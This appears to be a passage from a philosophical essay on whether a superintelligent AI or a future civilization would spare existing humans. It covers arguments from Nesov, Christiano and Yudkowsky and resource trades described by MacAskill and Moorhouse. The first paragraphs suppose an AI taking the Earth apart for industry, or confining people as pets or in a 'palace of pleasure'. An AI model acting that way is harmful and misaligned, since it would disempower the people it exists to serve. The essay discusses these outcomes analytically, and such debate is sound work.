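A commenter on Nesov's essay, replying to a similar comparison, points out that billionaires often refuse small requests because they can't afford to grant every request of that kind. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost over $600 billion, far more than Arnault has, whereas there is only one humanity to save. Nesov adds that a superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no reason to mistreat them the way farmers mistreat animals for profit. He therefore thinks that even slight concern for humanity could be enough to give it a good life on a small share of resources.

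The AI researcher Paul Christiano, one of Yudkowsky's opponents, argued in an exchange about Soares's essay on cosmopolitan values that AIs might care a little about what happens to humans. People often care a little about creatures that have no power over them. But whether that is enough depends on how expensive it is to keep humans alive. One commenter imagines an AI that would pay one dollar to keep someone alive while its industry takes the Earth apart. A dollar wouldn't then buy air, food and a safe place to live. The AI's concern is most likely to fall short in the first years of expansion, when it would give up the most by sparing the Earth.

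An AI that cared slightly about people could also care in the wrong way. It might value human happiness and lock everyone in a palace of pleasure, or preserve something that only resembles people. The commenters also disagree about whether humans under a much more powerful mind would be pets. One thinks it is better to be a happy pet than dead. Another says people might have great freedom in their personal lives even if they no longer affected the course of civilization. That freedom would be enough for the own-values claim, provided the more powerful mind left people's values alone.

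Yudkowsky is right that if someone doesn't care about people at all, the fact that keeping them alive would take few resources gives no reason to do it. But a wise and secure civilization presumably cares about its people, so the resources needed would be a poor excuse for letting them die.

### Trade between people with different values

Those who want to keep existing people may not need to persuade everyone else if they have something to trade. In *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a multimillionaire who loves Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait. He has a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of these coins because their owners would rather have his money.

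Most people might want an ordinary kind of utopia, while a few want as much well-being as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Existing people are well placed to make such a bargain, because many would care most about places near home, while supporters of the total view have no reason to prefer one galaxy to another that is equally useful. Even if those who wanted to keep existing people controlled only a millionth of all resources, they would have about 4,000 galaxies, far more than they needed.

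MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade works much less well when both sides value every extra galaxy as much as the last, because each side then loses as much value with every galaxy it gives up as with the first. The two sides might still agree if one use of resources served both, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom create beings who have both. But a human being is unlikely to be the most efficient source of bliss, so people who want humans to survive and people who want the most bliss would probably have to divide the galaxies instead.

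The timing of a bargain also matters. People who mainly want to live comfortably might accept a small share now. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that once these people are extremely rich and have met their ordinary needs, they may care mostly about goods they can never have enough of, and a small share will no longer satisfy them.

Trade could also fail if too few people hold power. If none of the people in power care whether existing people survive, existing people may have nothing to bargain with. A majority could ban what a minority values most. More galaxies would not help Ines and Tomas, since both care about what happens on every planet.

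MacAskill and Moorhouse are most worried about threats. They imagine Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. This problem is worse for people because keeping them takes so few resources. A threat could force someone who cares deeply about eight billion particular people to give up thousands of galaxies to protect them, while killing them might take almost no resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is not obvious that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.
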